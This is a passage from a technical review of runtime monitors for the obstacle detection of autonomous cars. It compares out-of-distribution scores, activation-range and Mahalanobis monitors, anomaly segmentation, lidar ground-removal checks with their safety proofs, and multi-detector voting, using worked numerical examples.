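The autoencoder learns to reconstruct familiar scenes, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar one. In principle this can detect both covariate and semantic shift, but averaging the error over the whole image can hide a small object. Suppose an image has a million pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and ordinary images have average squared errors between 0.008 and 0.012. The timber covers 400 pixels, and the autoencoder reconstructs asphalt in its place, with a squared error of 0.25 at each pixel. This raises the average by only 0.0001, much less than the variation among ordinary images. Scoring small regions separately avoids the problem.

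Dense fog can cause the opposite problem, because a smooth grey image is easy to rebuild and may produce a smaller error than a clear street full of detail. An autoencoder can also become so good at copying images that it rebuilds unfamiliar objects accurately.

Autoencoders remain in use, for instance in SMIRK's monitor. The recent example in the survey by Schotschneider and colleagues, from 2024, was tested on handwritten digits, clothing and small household objects, which are much simpler than streets. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, argue that autoencoders trained on limited data typically fail to represent complex scenes well enough. They propose using a network already trained on far more images.

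### Density models on foundation-model features

A vision foundation model is a large network trained on a huge and varied collection of images for general use. It turns an image into a feature vector, a list of perhaps 768 numbers that describes the content and appearance of the image. Keser and colleagues, a team from the car supplier Continental and several universities, use these vectors in three steps:

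1. They run the classifier's training images through the foundation model and record the feature vectors.
2. They fit a density model, which estimates how common each kind of vector is in the training data.
3. They compute the density of each new image's vector f. A low density means that the image is unlike the training data.

The cheapest version skips the density and measures the angle between f and the average training vector. A Gaussian mixture represents the training data as several bell-shaped clusters, which might correspond to narrow streets, wide roads and so on:

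p(f) = Σ πₖ N(f | μₖ, Σₖ)

Here πₖ is the share of the data in cluster k, μₖ is its centre and Σₖ describes its spread. A normalizing flow can represent more complicated shapes. It learns a reversible function g that turns the training vectors into a single standard bell-shaped cluster:

p(f) = N(g(f) | 0, I) × |det J(f)|

The last factor corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around f.

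The benchmark compares four foundation models, in several sizes, and five ways of modelling their features. The researchers fitted every monitor to the Cityscapes training images and used other Cityscapes images as the ordinary test data. They set the threshold so that each monitor accepted 95% of the ordinary images, and measured how many shifted images it also accepted. The table gives the results for one of the strongest combinations, a version of Grounding DINO with a normalizing flow.

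| Shift | Shifted images accepted as ordinary |
|---|---|
| Real lost cargo on the road | 16% |
| Objects inserted by an image generator | 2% |
| Light artificial fog | 36% |
| Dense artificial fog | 0% |
| Artificial lens flare | 5% |
| Real fog | 8% |
| Real night | 2% |
| Real snow | 4% |
| Real rain | 35% |

No other method in the comparison detected both kinds of shift as well. The method did better on artificial rain than on real rain, probably because artificial rain puts drops on the lens, while real rain changes the street but may leave much of the image clear. The result depends heavily on the density model. When the angle to the average vector replaced the flow, the same network accepted 52% of the lost-cargo images and 82% of those with inserted objects.

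Performance on the road will probably be worse than in these tests. The researchers tried many combinations, and the best of many usually looks better on the test images than on new ones. The lost-cargo images come from different recordings than Cityscapes, so some of the separation may be due to the place or the image processing. The inserted objects avoid this problem because they appear in Cityscapes images, but the image generator may leave traces that a monitor can detect. Keser and colleagues explain in an earlier version of their paper that they set the threshold using a few ordinary and shifted images, so the complete monitor needs examples of a shift even though the density model does not.

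Keser and colleagues also tested a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, on images of Indian roads. Its mean intersection over union (IoU), which measures how well the predicted areas overlap the true ones, was 43.6% on all the images and 49.4% on the quarter that the monitor rated most familiar. The monitor was therefore somewhat useful for predicting errors, but raising the mean IoU by about six percentage points required rejecting three quarters of the images.

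### The range of each activation

Monitors on internal activations can use values that the classifier computes anyway. The simplest kind records the lowest and highest value of each activation over the training data and adds a small margin δ:

mᵢ = lowest value − δ, Mᵢ = highest value + δ

The monitor raises an alarm if any activation i falls outside the range from mᵢ to Mᵢ. Researchers call this box abstraction, because the ranges for two activations form a rectangle and the ranges for three form a box.

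Suppose the monitor reads two activations, and five training regions give the pairs (2, 6), (3, 5), (4, 7), (5, 9) and (6, 8). The first activation ranges from 2 to 6 and the second from 5 to 9. With a margin of 0.5, the permitted ranges are 1.5 to 6.5 and 4.5 to 9.5. In a new frame, the region containing the fallen timber gives the pair (5, 11). The first value is within its range, but 11 is above 9.5, so the monitor raises an alarm.

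Another unfamiliar object might give the pair (6, 5). Both values are within their ranges, so the monitor raises no alarm. Yet the combination is unusual, because a high first value always came with a high second value in the training data. Cheng and colleagues describe a remedy, which is to group the training data into clusters and draw a box around each. Here one box could cover the first three pairs and another the last two. The pair (6, 5) lies outside both, so this version raises an alarm.

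Two groups developed the method independently in 2019 and 2020. By design, the monitor never raises an alarm on an image used to record the ranges, but it can raise false alarms on new images. If a network has 1,000 activations and each leaves its range in 0.1% of ordinary new frames, independently of the others, 63% of those frames will cause a false alarm. Engineers can widen the margin or tolerate a few values outside their ranges, but the monitor then catches fewer unfamiliar objects. A single odd training image, such as one taken facing the sun, can also widen the ranges permanently.

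A coarser variant records only which activations are above zero. It raises an alarm if the pattern is new, or if it differs from every recorded pattern in more than a set number of places. In the example, all the values are above zero, so this variant would miss both unfamiliar objects. It needs many more activations to be informative. Boxes still appear to be a practical option. In their survey, Schotschneider and colleagues report that a 2024 version for object detectors achieved strong results on two driving datasets with little extra computing.

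### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance takes into account how activations vary together. The monitor calculates the mean μ of the training activations and their covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each activation and the covariance of each pair. The squared distance of a new set of activations z is

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

In the example, the mean is (4, 7), both variances are 2 and the covariance is 1.6. If a new pair differs from the mean by u and v, the formula becomes D² = (2u² + 2v² − 3.2uv) / 1.44. The table compares this distance with the straight-line distance and the single box.

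| Pair | Difference from the mean | Straight-line distance | D² | Inside the box? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8), a training pair | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 2.5 | Yes |
| (6, 9), new | (2, 2) | 2.8 | 2.2 | Yes |
| (6, 5), new | (2, −2) | 2.8 | 20 | Yes |
| (5, 11), new | (1, 4) | 4.1 | 14.7 | No |

No training pair has a D² above 2.5, so a threshold of 5 separates both unfamiliar objects from the rest. The straight-line distance can't separate (6, 9), which follows the usual pattern, from (6, 5), which breaks it.

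Researchers introduced the method for neural networks in 2018, usually with a separate mean for each class and one shared covariance matrix. It works poorly if the activations of a class form several clusters or a curved shape. The bell-curve assumption can also make the threshold far too strict. For a single activation, a bell curve puts only 0.3% of values more than three standard deviations from the mean. Cheng and colleagues recommend Chebyshev's inequality instead, which holds for any distribution but guarantees only that the share is at most one ninth, or about 11%. Counting false alarms on ordinary images not used to build the monitor gives a better estimate than either.

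Straight-line distance remains attractive because it is simple. *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring* (Chen and Wang, 2025), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology with a supervisor from Volvo Cars, uses it in a monitor that shares its features with the object detector. The detector was the small version of YOLOv5, a widely used network, and the training data were 32,608 street scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. Chen and Wang tested the monitor with more than 20 levels of two kinds of artificial noise, with other simulated towns, and with unrelated everyday photographs.

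Training images from the reference town had distances of about 180 to 200, images from other towns 220 to 260, and unrelated photographs 260 to 280. As the researchers added noise, the distance grew and the detector's accuracy fell, so a monitor could use the distance to detect falling accuracy. They proposed a threshold of about 240, which is the middle of the range for other towns, so the monitor would reject many images of ordinary streets.

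The thesis reports that filtering improved the detector's mean IoU by 24.6%, from 0.0284 to 0.0354, on noisy images with distances between 235 and 245. Both values are close to zero, so the detector was nearly useless on these images with or without the filter. Chen and Wang list reliance on simulation among the limitations and warn that a strict threshold may reject slightly unusual images that a car must handle. The thesis therefore supports the link between distance and accuracy under noise, but gives little reason to trust the particular threshold.

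### Softmax, entropy and energy

The monitors that need the least computation use the classifier's output. One of them checks the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the most likely label, and raises an alarm when it is low. As described earlier, this probability often stays high for unfamiliar images. In an illustration by Cheng and colleagues, a network trained to read digits classified 10,000 pictures of clothing and gave about 4,000 of them a probability of at least 0.95 for some digit.

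Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a constant T before the softmax. With raw scores of 5 for road and 1 for obstacle, the road probability is 0.98, and T = 4 reduces it to 0.73. In the digit example, a temperature of 3 and a cut-off of 0.6 rejected many of the clothing pictures and kept most of the digits. A method called ODIN also changes the image slightly to raise the winning probability, which tends to rise more for familiar images. This change requires extra passes through the network for each frame.

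Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over all the labels:

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

The entropy of the class probabilities can carry more information than the winning probability if there are many classes. Suppose a network with 19 classes gives "road" a probability of 0.5. If "pavement" gets the other 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If the other 18 classes share it equally, the entropy is 2.14, but the winning probability is still 0.5. High entropy may be harmless, though. A network that splits its probability equally between "car" and "lorry" also has an entropy of 0.69, and both are obstacles. Adding up the probabilities of all obstacle classes before computing the entropy avoids this false alarm.

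For a classifier with only two labels, entropy adds no information beyond the winning probability. Both measures, and the temperature-scaled probability, depend only on the gap between the two raw scores, so they rank regions in the same order. Replacing one with another changes the threshold but not which errors the monitor can catch.

The energy score, which dates from 2020, keeps information that softmax discards:

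E = −log(exp(r) + exp(o))

Here r and o are the raw scores for road and obstacle. Scores of 5 and 1 give an energy of −5.02. Scores of −5 and −9 give an energy of 4.98, although the softmax probabilities are the same in both cases. A high energy means that neither label fits well, so the monitor would raise an alarm only in the second case. The energy score fails if an unfamiliar object produces a large raw score, which is possible according to the theorem by Hein and colleagues.

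These scores did badly on road images in a benchmark by Keser and colleagues, who applied them to a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes and tested them on images with lost cargo, inserted objects, dense artificial fog or artificial rain. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, the energy score accepted 97% to 99% of the shifted ones, no better than chance. Entropy accepted 86% to 90%, and the foundation-model monitor accepted at most 16%.

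A small object changes the output for only a few pixels, so a score for the whole image may barely change. That can't be the full explanation, because fog changes the entire image and the energy score missed it too. GradNorm, which measures how strongly the network's weights would have to change to fit a different output, accepted only 6% of the foggy images but 94% of those with inserted objects. Engineers who tested it only in fog would greatly overestimate its ability to detect inserted objects.

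### Disagreement between several predictions

An ensemble is a group of classifiers that engineers train separately, usually from different random starting weights. The classifiers have learned to give similar answers for familiar images, but their answers may differ for unfamiliar ones. Dropout is a substitute that needs only one trained network. The software switches off a random selection of the network's units, repeats the calculation with other selections, and compares the results.

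One measure of disagreement subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the average prediction:

disagreement = H(average p) − average of H(p)

Suppose four members give obstacle probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95. Their average, 0.5, has an entropy of 0.69, while each individual prediction has an entropy of 0.20. The disagreement is the difference, 0.49. If all four members give 0.5, the disagreement is zero, even though each prediction is itself uncertain. Measuring disagreement therefore helps to separate unfamiliar objects from familiar but ambiguous ones. For safety, the monitor should respond to both.

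An ensemble can respond to either kind of shift, but only if its members make different errors. They usually share their training data, so all of them may label the timber "road" with high confidence. An ensemble also takes a lot of computing time. If one pass takes 20 ms, five passes in a row take 100 ms, which is all the time between two frames.

Support for using ensembles and dropout on roads still comes largely from older work. Keser and colleagues included neither among their seven comparison methods, and Schotschneider and colleagues illustrate dropout with the classification of small photographs.

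### Monitors trained on the classifier's errors

The monitors described so far respond to unusual images or uncertain outputs. A learned error predictor instead predicts whether the classifier is wrong. To build one, engineers run the trained classifier on labelled images, mark each result as right or wrong, and train a second network to predict the mark.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built a monitor for a detector that finds people. They labelled an image unsafe if the detector had missed at least one person. The monitor turns the detector's internal features into a vector of 64 numbers, does the same with a foundation model's features, and measures the angle between the two vectors. Training makes the angle small for safe images and large for unsafe ones. Two random vectors of 64 numbers are nearly perpendicular, so in theory an image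 that either network handles poorly should also produce a large angle and cause an alarm.

The researchers used about 64,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, for training and validation, and 2,693 for testing. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people. With a monitor that falsely rejected 5% of the safe images, it found 84.5% of the people in the images that remained. Three OOD methods raised the figure only to 65.1–65.5%. They probably helped so little because the detector often misses people who are small or partly hidden, and images of such people need not be unusual.

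The advantage nearly disappeared under distribution shift. Averaged over six other collections, including sketches, paintings and bad weather, the detector found 34.2% of the people in images the new monitor accepted and 32.8% in those the best OOD method accepted. In bad weather alone, the figures were 71.4% and 68.3%. The paper claims large margins over OOD methods here, but the averages do not support this. An error predictor learns which familiar situations are difficult, and this knowledge may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

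The recall figures also leave out people in the rejected images, so they don't show how many dangerous misses the monitor caught. In this experiment, an image counts as unsafe even if the missed person is 200 m away. To match the example car's requirement, the labels would have to count only misses in the car's path within 40 m.

Collecting enough errors takes a lot of labelled data. If the classifier persistently misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, engineers need labelled data from 100,000 encounters to get 100 examples. They also have to repeat the work when they retrain the classifier, because its errors will change. Some researchers instead train a monitor to predict the detector's average accuracy on a frame. Yatbaz and colleagues object that average accuracy doesn't directly show whether to raise an alarm. A frame with nine detected cars and one missed pedestrian could have a good average.

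### From whole images to regions and objects

Researchers developed many of these methods for networks that give one label to a whole photograph. A street scene contains many objects, and an activation may respond to only a small part of it. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues faced this problem when they adapted an activation-range monitor to an object detector at Audi, in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (2022). The original monitor had separate ranges for each class. The activations from an image with a car and a pedestrian would have counted towards the ranges of both classes, although most had nothing to do with the pedestrian. The researchers therefore used a single set of ranges for all street scenes.

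Their monitor counts the activations in each image that are more than about two standard deviations from their mean. It raises an alarm if no more than about 5 of 100 ordinary calibration images have a count at least as high. The monitor responded to noise that people could barely see but that severely impaired the detector. It also ranked all 100 test images from KITTI, another dataset recorded from a car in a German city, as more unusual than every calibration image. A new camera or city could therefore trigger alarms throughout a journey, even if the detector still works.

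Scoring each object separately shows where the problem is, but the object's size then affects the score. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) gives an invented example in which small boxes get higher distance scores than big ones, even for familiar objects. A single threshold then rejects many familiar objects in small boxes and accepts all the unfamiliar ones in big boxes. On a road, small boxes mostly contain distant objects, so the monitor would tend to raise false alarms about objects far away and miss unfamiliar objects close to the car.

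Their method, PLUM, compares each object only with familiar objects of similar size that also do, or also don't, touch the edge of the image:

1. It averages the network's features inside the box and scales the result to length 1.
2. It calculates the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. The features have 2,048 values, so the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million different entries, and PLUM blends it with a simpler matrix to keep the estimate stable.
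3. It corrects the distance for any remaining effect of size and ranks the result among the reference objects of the same group.

If 3 of 999 reference objects look at least as unusual as the new one, its rank is (1 + 3) / 1,000 = 0.004. An alarm threshold of 0.01 limits false alarms to 1% within each group, whatever the distribution of the scores. This guarantee holds only if new familiar objects are statistically interchangeable with the reference objects. In fog they aren't, so false alarms may exceed 1%. The guarantee also doesn't cover missed alarms.

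In one of the paper's examples, a detector labelled a giraffe "horse" with a confidence of 0.96, and PLUM gave it a rank of 0.002. When the familiar objects came from the driving dataset BDD100K, PLUM ranked an unfamiliar object as more unusual than a familiar one 95.1% of the time in one test and 97.5% in another. But the unfamiliar objects came from general photo collections, so differences in photographic style may have made them easier to distinguish. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which the advantage of a well-known method largely disappeared once both kinds of object came from the same collection. They propose checking whether the score also separates boxes that contain only background, which would show that it is partly detecting the source of the image.

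The best layer to monitor depends on the network and the task. Lee and colleagues use the last layer before the parts specific to the known classes, because those parts may discard what makes an unknown object different. Hashemi and colleagues monitor the last hidden layers. For lidar-based detectors, Yatbaz and colleagues report that early layers are more informative, since their finer spatial resolution suits the sparse measurements.

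Dividing the image into regions also makes false alarms more likely. If a monitor scores 50 regions in each frame and falsely rejects 5% of ordinary regions, independently of one another, 92% of ordinary frames will contain at least one false alarm. The threshold for rejecting a region therefore has to be much stricter than the threshold for rejecting a whole image. Some methods score every pixel to produce a map of unknown objects, which can serve as a second obstacle detector.

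### Costs, and the alarms these monitors can support

Every monitor needs ordinary images that were not used to build it, so that engineers can set its threshold. The table lists what else each monitor needs.

| Monitor | Other data | Access to the classifier | Extra computing per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-quality checks | Examples of blur, glare and blockage | None | Very little |
| Autoencoder | The classifier's training images | None | A second network |
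| Density of foundation-model features | The training images and a few shifted ones | None | A second, large network |
| Activation ranges | The training images | Activations | Little |
| Mahalanobis distance | The training images, with labels for class means | Activations | Little |
| Softmax, entropy, energy | None | Output or raw scores | Almost none |
| Ensemble of five | The training images, with labels | Ability to train more copies | Four more classifiers |
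| Five dropout passes | None | A network that supports dropout | Up to four more passes |
| Learned error predictor | Many labelled errors | Usually activations | A second network, large if it uses a foundation model |

A car maker that buys its classifier from a supplier may be unable to read the classifier's activations. In that case, it is limited to monitors that rely only on the image or the classifier's output.

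The requirement for the example car includes a visibility alarm, which slows the car down, and a braking alarm for a missed object. A whole-image score suits the visibility alarm, which doesn't have to locate anything and has a full second, or ten frames, to respond. But the usual benchmark threshold, which rejects 5% of ordinary frames, would produce 1,800 rejections an hour, while the requirement permits only one needless slowdown an hour. Requiring several rejections in a row helps less than one might expect, because a harmless street can look unusual for many frames.

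Before raising the braking alarm, the monitor must establish that something solid is in the car's path within 40 m. A region score can flag an unusual patch of the image, but the patch might be timber, wet leaves or a painted advertisement on the asphalt. Braking hard for all of them would exceed the limit of one needless emergency stop in 1,000 hours. To tell them apart, the car needs evidence of height and distance, which an unfamiliarity score doesn't provide.

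## Running a second obstacle detector beside the classifier

A second obstacle detector can supply some of the height and distance evidence that an unfamiliarity score lacks. The detector searches the road separately from the classifier, and the monitor raises an alarm if it marks an obstacle in the car's path where the classifier marks road.

Engineers have long checked one system against another, but *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is difficult for complex visual tasks because they have no straightforward alternative to a deep network.

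Detecting an obstacle is easier than identifying it. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, argue that a car can avoid a collision without knowing what the obstacle is, because the planner only needs to know which areas are occupied. An obstacle's height matters only if the car might fit underneath. Underestimating an obstacle's distance makes the car stop early, but overestimating it, for example by placing a van 2 m too far away, could cause a collision.

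### Finding unknown objects in the same camera image

Anomaly segmentation marks the pixels that fit none of the classes a network was trained on. The simplest version takes a network that sorts pixels into the 19 Cityscapes classes and computes one of the scores described earlier, such as softmax confidence or energy, for each pixel.

Some newer networks score each class separately, so the scores need not add up to 1. A pixel of ordinary asphalt might score 0.95 for "road" and 0.05 for all the other classes together, for a total of 1.00. A pixel on the fallen timber might score 0.15 for "road" and 0.10 for the rest, for a total of 0.25. The low total marks the timber as unknown. A method called RbA ("rejected by all") works roughly this way. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares a version of it with a newer method that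 uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with text.

Many methods also need examples of unknown objects. Engineers cut objects out of everyday photographs, paste them into street scenes and train the network to mark them. The network may then learn to recognise the pasted edges or the mismatched lighting, which real obstacles such as timber don't have.

To turn the marked pixels into a braking alarm, the monitor has to check that they lie on the road and estimate their distance. With one camera, it can estimate distance by assuming the road is flat. If the camera is 1.5 m above the road and the bottom of the object appears at an angle θ below the horizon, the distance is 1.5 / tan θ. An angle of 2.15° gives 40 m. But if the car's nose rises or dips by half a degree and the software doesn't correct for it, the same object appears to be 32 m or 52 m away, respectively. The image also doesn't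 show directly whether the object has any height.

### What the road-obstacle tests contain

Researchers usually test these methods on three collections, two of which have several parts.

| Test | Contents |
|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 2,104 labelled frames from 112 stereo video sequences, with lost cargo and other small objects on the road |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 275 test images chosen from Lost and Found, with new labels |
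| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000 test images made by pasting objects into Cityscapes scenes |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, RoadAnomaly21 | 100 test images with unusual objects, such as animals, anywhere in the scene |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, RoadObstacle21 | 327 test images with objects on the road ahead |

RoadObstacle21 is closest to the example car's task. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, the dataset's images come from Germany and Switzerland and cover 12 combinations of road, light and weather. Only the drivable area counts towards the score, so marking a harmless roadside wall doesn't lower a method's score. Fishyscapes Static is less convincing evidence for methods that learned from pasted objects, because its test objects are also pasted.

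One common score is the false-positive rate at 95% detection. The tester adjusts the threshold until the method marks 95% of the obstacle pixels, then measures the share of ordinary pixels it also marks. Several methods kept this rate below 5% in the comparison by Shoeb and colleagues.

Even a much lower rate can leave many false obstacles. Suppose an image has 800,000 road pixels, timber covers 400 of them, and the false-positive rate is 0.5%. The method marks 380 timber pixels and about 4,000 ordinary ones, so only 9% of the marked pixels are timber. Average precision, another common score, reflects this problem because it measures the share of marked pixels that are correct, averaged over all thresholds.

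Both scores count pixels, which gives nearby obstacles more weight. Suppose a test contains one box close to the car that covers 50,000 pixels and ten distant boxes of 200 pixels each. A method that marks the near box perfectly and misses all the others still finds 96% of the obstacle pixels. SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore also scores whole objects, by checking how well each marked patch overlaps with an obstacle and counting missed obstacles and false patches. None of these scores gives the most informative result for the example car, which would be the share of objects at least 10 cm high that the method finds while the car is still more than 23 m away.

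The tests also provide little information about how errors persist. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* criticises RoadObstacle21 for its lack of temporal precision, and *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) addresses the same task in video.

### Finding whatever rises above the road

Lidar measures height and distance directly, so a monitor can look for solid objects without a neural network. The check has four steps:

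1. **Fit the ground.** A common method chooses three lidar points at random, draws a plane through them and counts the other points close to it. After many attempts, the software keeps the plane with the most points.
2. **Remove the ground.** The software discards every point within a few centimetres of the plane.
3. **Cluster the rest.** It groups neighbouring points into objects and discards isolated points, which are often noise.
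4. **Compare with the classifier.** It projects each group into the camera image. If the group is in the car's path and the classifier labels that region "road", the detectors disagree.

A single plane fits only a flat road. If the road starts to climb at a 2% gradient 20 m ahead of the car, its surface is 40 cm above the plane at a distance of 40 m and looks like an obstacle. The fourth step can also go wrong if the sensors are misaligned. An error of half a degree makes an object at 40 m appear to shift sideways by 35 cm, which is enough to place a narrow object in the wrong region.

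Depth Clustering, the algorithm that Bansal and colleagues use, copes with gradual slopes because it compares each lidar point with the one below it. A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, so it records the scene as columns of points. The algorithm assumes that the lowest point in each column lies on the road. It then works upwards and calculates the angle α of the line between each pair of neighbouring points from their difference in height Δz and in horizontal distance Δx:

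α = arctan(|Δz| / |Δx|)

If α changes by more than 10° from one pair to the next, the upper point belongs to an obstacle, and so do all the points above it in the same column.

Suppose the example car has a lidar 2 m above the road, with beams 0.2° apart. One beam hits the road 20.0 m away and the next hits it at 20.7 m. Both points are at road level, so the line between them slopes at 0°. The third beam hits the front of the timber, 17 cm beyond the second point and 6 cm higher. The line between those two points slopes at about 19°, so the algorithm marks the timber as an obstacle.

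### What the researchers prove

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves when the ground-removal step recognises an obstacle. In the simplest case, two neighbouring beams hit an upright obstacle. The line between these two points is vertical, at 90°, while the line between the previous two points, on level road, is at 0°. The angle rises from 0° to 90° in two steps, because the line from the last road point to the first obstacle point comes in between. At least one step is therefore 45° or more, which exceeds the 10° threshold, so the algorithm can't mistake the obstacle for road.

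If only one beam hits the obstacle, the result depends on how high the beam strikes and how far in front of the obstacle the previous beam reached the road. The proof also covers sloping obstacle surfaces, objects that don't touch the ground, changes in the road's gradient and small errors in measured distance. It rests on three main assumptions:

- Every beam that hits the road or a solid object within range returns a signal strong enough for the lidar to record. Rain, fog, dust, smoke and surfaces that are very reflective, absorbent or transparent can break this assumption.
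- The obstacle is wide enough for a beam to hit it. For the lidar on Waymo's test cars, this means about 17 cm at a distance of 75 m.
- At least one beam reaches the road in front of the obstacle. On the same cars, the main lidar's lowest beam reaches the road 6.7 m away, so closer objects need another sensor.

For the example car, the vertical gaps between beams are the tightest limit. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023), which applies the same work to air taxis, cautiously requires an obstacle to return two consecutive points. An object at least twice as high as the gap between neighbouring beams always returns two.

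*Perception Simplex* then derives a safe speed. If the lidar always detects an object from distance D, the car brakes at rate a and the delay is L, the car can stop in time at any speed up to

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

The following limits assume that the example car brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 s, the obstacle is stationary, and the beams are 0.2° apart.

| Height of the obstacle | Always detected from | Safe speed |
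|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 14 m | 37 km/h |
| 15 cm (the timber) | 21 m | 48 km/h |
| 30 cm | 43 m | 72 km/h |
| 50 cm | 72 m | 95 km/h |

This lidar doesn't meet the example car's requirement to detect a 10 cm object before it is 23 m away. It may well detect one earlier if the beams happen to strike at the right height, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. To guarantee detection at 23 m, the beams would have to be about 0.12° apart. Otherwise the car would have to drive more slowly, or its designers would have to rely on measured detection rates for low objects.

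The proof also stops at ground removal, so it doesn't cover the later steps that group points and filter out noise. A noise filter could discard the two points that the proof depends on. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave those steps to future work.

### How the check performed

Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on real data, using 16 clear-weather scenes chosen at random from a Waymo dataset. After they excluded objects that were too close or posed no risk of collision, 7,565 labelled obstacles remained. The algorithm detected 7,402 of these by the automatic criteria. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that none was a real miss. They attributed 153 to the size or position of the human-drawn label and 10 to the algorithm splitting one vehicle into two parts.

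Zero misses in 7,565 cases is good evidence that the check finds ordinary traffic in clear weather. If the cases were independent, we could be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 1 in 2,500. But many of them are the same vehicle in successive frames, so the evidence is weaker than that. The people who designed the test also made the final judgement on every doubtful case. And because the labels covered mostly vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, the result is little evidence that the check would find timber or a low box.

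In *Perception Simplex*, the researchers connected the check to Apollo 5.0, Baidu's driving software, in a simulator. A car approached a stationary vehicle at eight speeds and from ten distances, in three configurations. In one, the driving software worked alone. In another, the researchers removed the vehicle from the software's detections. In the third, the car braked from the first moment, which gave the best possible result. They ran each combination of speed, distance and configuration ten times, for a total of 2,400 simulations.

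Up to the calculated safe speed of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), the car with the removed detections avoided as many collisions as the car that braked immediately. At higher speeds it collided more often, because the lidar might detect the vehicle too late. The test supports the calculation, but the researchers created the misses themselves, so the test doesn't show how often the check would catch misses that arise on the road.

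The safe speed also depends on an optimistic delay of 0.01 s. In the researchers' measurements, the worst times for detecting an obstacle and handling the fault add up to 0.048 s. That difference hardly affects the safe speed, but with the 0.5 s that the example car's brakes take to engage, the simulated car's limit falls from 64 km/h to 52 km/h.

Bad weather remains the main weakness. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze reduces the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog reduces it to a hundredth, which would turn 75 m into 75 cm. This is probably much too pessimistic, because the rule includes only the effect of the air, while a lidar's range in clear air depends mostly on how the reflected light spreads out. Including both effects, with the same fog value (an attenuation of 10 per kilometre), gives a range of about 47 m. This calculation still leaves out false returns from the fog itself.

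### Low, flat and dark objects

The lidar check can miss obstacles for reasons mostly unrelated to the classifier's errors. A metal sheet lying flat on the road may fit between two beams. A ramp-shaped object with a slope of less than 10° counts as road. A pothole doesn't rise above the road, so a check for raised points misses it unless engineers add a rule for holes.

Dark objects return less light to the lidar. If an object fills the beam and reflects a quarter as much light as a paler one, the lidar can detect it at roughly half the distance. A glossy black car can be even harder to detect, because its surface may reflect most of the light away from the sensor.

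A solid object that returns no light still hides the road behind it, leaving a gap in the ground points. If the check requires ground points before it reports the road as clear, it reports such a gap as unknown. But wet asphalt can leave similar gaps, so the car will slow down more often in rain.

### Detectors that vote inside a safety zone

Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues at Clausthal University of Technology describe a Function Monitor that compares the results of several learned detectors (*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception in Automated Driving Systems*, 2024). It requires detectors using at least two different sources of sensor data to agree on the objects close to the car.

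The monitor first calculates a Safe Zone from the car's speed, steering angle, size and braking ability. It ignores objects outside the zone. Inside the zone, it compares every object from the camera detector with every object from the lidar detector. Two objects match if their class, distance, width and height are similar enough. If an object is still unmatched when a time limit expires, the result is "inconsistent".

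The time limit allows for sensors that deliver data at different rates, but it also delays the alarm. With a limit of 0.3 s, the example car would travel 4.2 m during the delay. The result is also "consistent" if both lists are empty, so the monitor can't detect an obstacle that both detectors miss.

The researchers tested the monitor on a stationary one-eighth-scale model car in three scenes. It correctly reported a disagreement when only the lidar detector detected a wooden dummy inside the zone. It raised no alarm when the dummy was outside the zone, or when both detectors detected a traffic light inside it. These tests show that the program works as intended, but not how well it would perform on a road. The detectors weren't fully independent, since both used the same type of network and took their distances from the same lidar camera.

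*Connected Dependability Cage* extends the idea to several detectors. A majority has to confirm each object in the Safe Zone, and the system excludes a detector that deviates too much. A separate Anomaly Monitor checks the camera image for unfamiliar scenes. If it finds one, the car is meant to switch to its non-learning detector, which groups lidar points and classifies each group by simple shape rules, such as a rectangle for a vehicle and a cylinder for a pedestrian.

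In a car park, the researchers stuck a picture of a car on a box and drove a Volkswagen ID.3 towards it. The camera detector labelled the box "truck" and the lidar detector gave it no class. The monitor reported the disagreement, and the car stopped. For an obstacle classifier, though, "truck" would have been a correct warning that something blocked the road. The detectors disagreed about the kind of object, so the test doesn't show that the monitor would catch a missed obstacle.

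In a second test, the Anomaly Monitor stopped the car for a person lying on the road. After the researchers retrained the system with recordings of the scene, it recognised the person and no longer raised the alarm. They retested it in the same scene, so the improvement may not extend to other places, clothes or positions.

Both tests used single detectors or pairs, and two detectors that disagree can't produce a majority. With three detectors, the voting rule makes a large difference. The table assumes that each detector misses 1 obstacle in 100, falsely reports an obstacle on 1 clear stretch in 100, and makes errors independently of the others.

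| Reports needed to brake | Obstacles missed | Clear stretches that cause braking |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 100 |
| Two of three | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| All three | 3 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

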